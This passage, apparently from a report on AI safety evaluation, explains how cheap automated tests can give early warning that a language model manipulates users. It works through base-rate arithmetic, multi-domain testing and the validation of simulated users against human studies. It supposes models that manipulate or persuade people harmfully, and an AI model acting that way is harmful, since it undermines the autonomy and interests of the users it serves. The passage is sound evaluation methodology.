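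### Cheap tests as early warnings

A narrow, inexpensive test can still be useful if developers investigate after a strong result and don't clear a model because of a weak one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously manipulative in some domain, and a test in one domain flags 40 percent of those models and 10 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous would rise from 10 percent to 31 percent if the test flagged it (40/130), but would fall only to 7 percent if it didn't (60/870).

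Testing three domains would work better, provided their errors were independent. In that case, 78 percent of dangerous models would set off at least one alarm, and a model that passed all three tests would have a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. However, 27 percent of safe models would also set off at least one alarm, and each of them would need a larger study. If the three tests shared a flaw, such as a prompt that the model usually refuses, passing all three would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

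This approach suits harmful manipulation better than some other dangers. Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to build more slowly than harm from other risks, and expects society to have some means of defence. A developer that misses a warning before release may therefore have time to notice misuse afterwards. A missed warning about biological weapons could be much harder to correct.

Automated tests cost the least, so developers can run them on every version of a model. They can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics or whether it persuades simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues explain that if manipulative tactics strongly predicted success, developers could estimate a model's effect on people before release from its behaviour alone. Their policy experiments didn't show a strong link. Counting tactics can still alert developers that a model has become more likely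 to try to manipulate users, which is useful in itself, but it can't replace an experiment with people.

Simulated users are also unreliable, because they can be harder or easier to persuade than people. Developers could gauge how far to trust an automated test by running it on several models already tested in human studies and checking whether it ranks them in the same order as those studies did. Five models would be the bare minimum, and a new kind of model would need another human study, because the test might work only for the older kinds.
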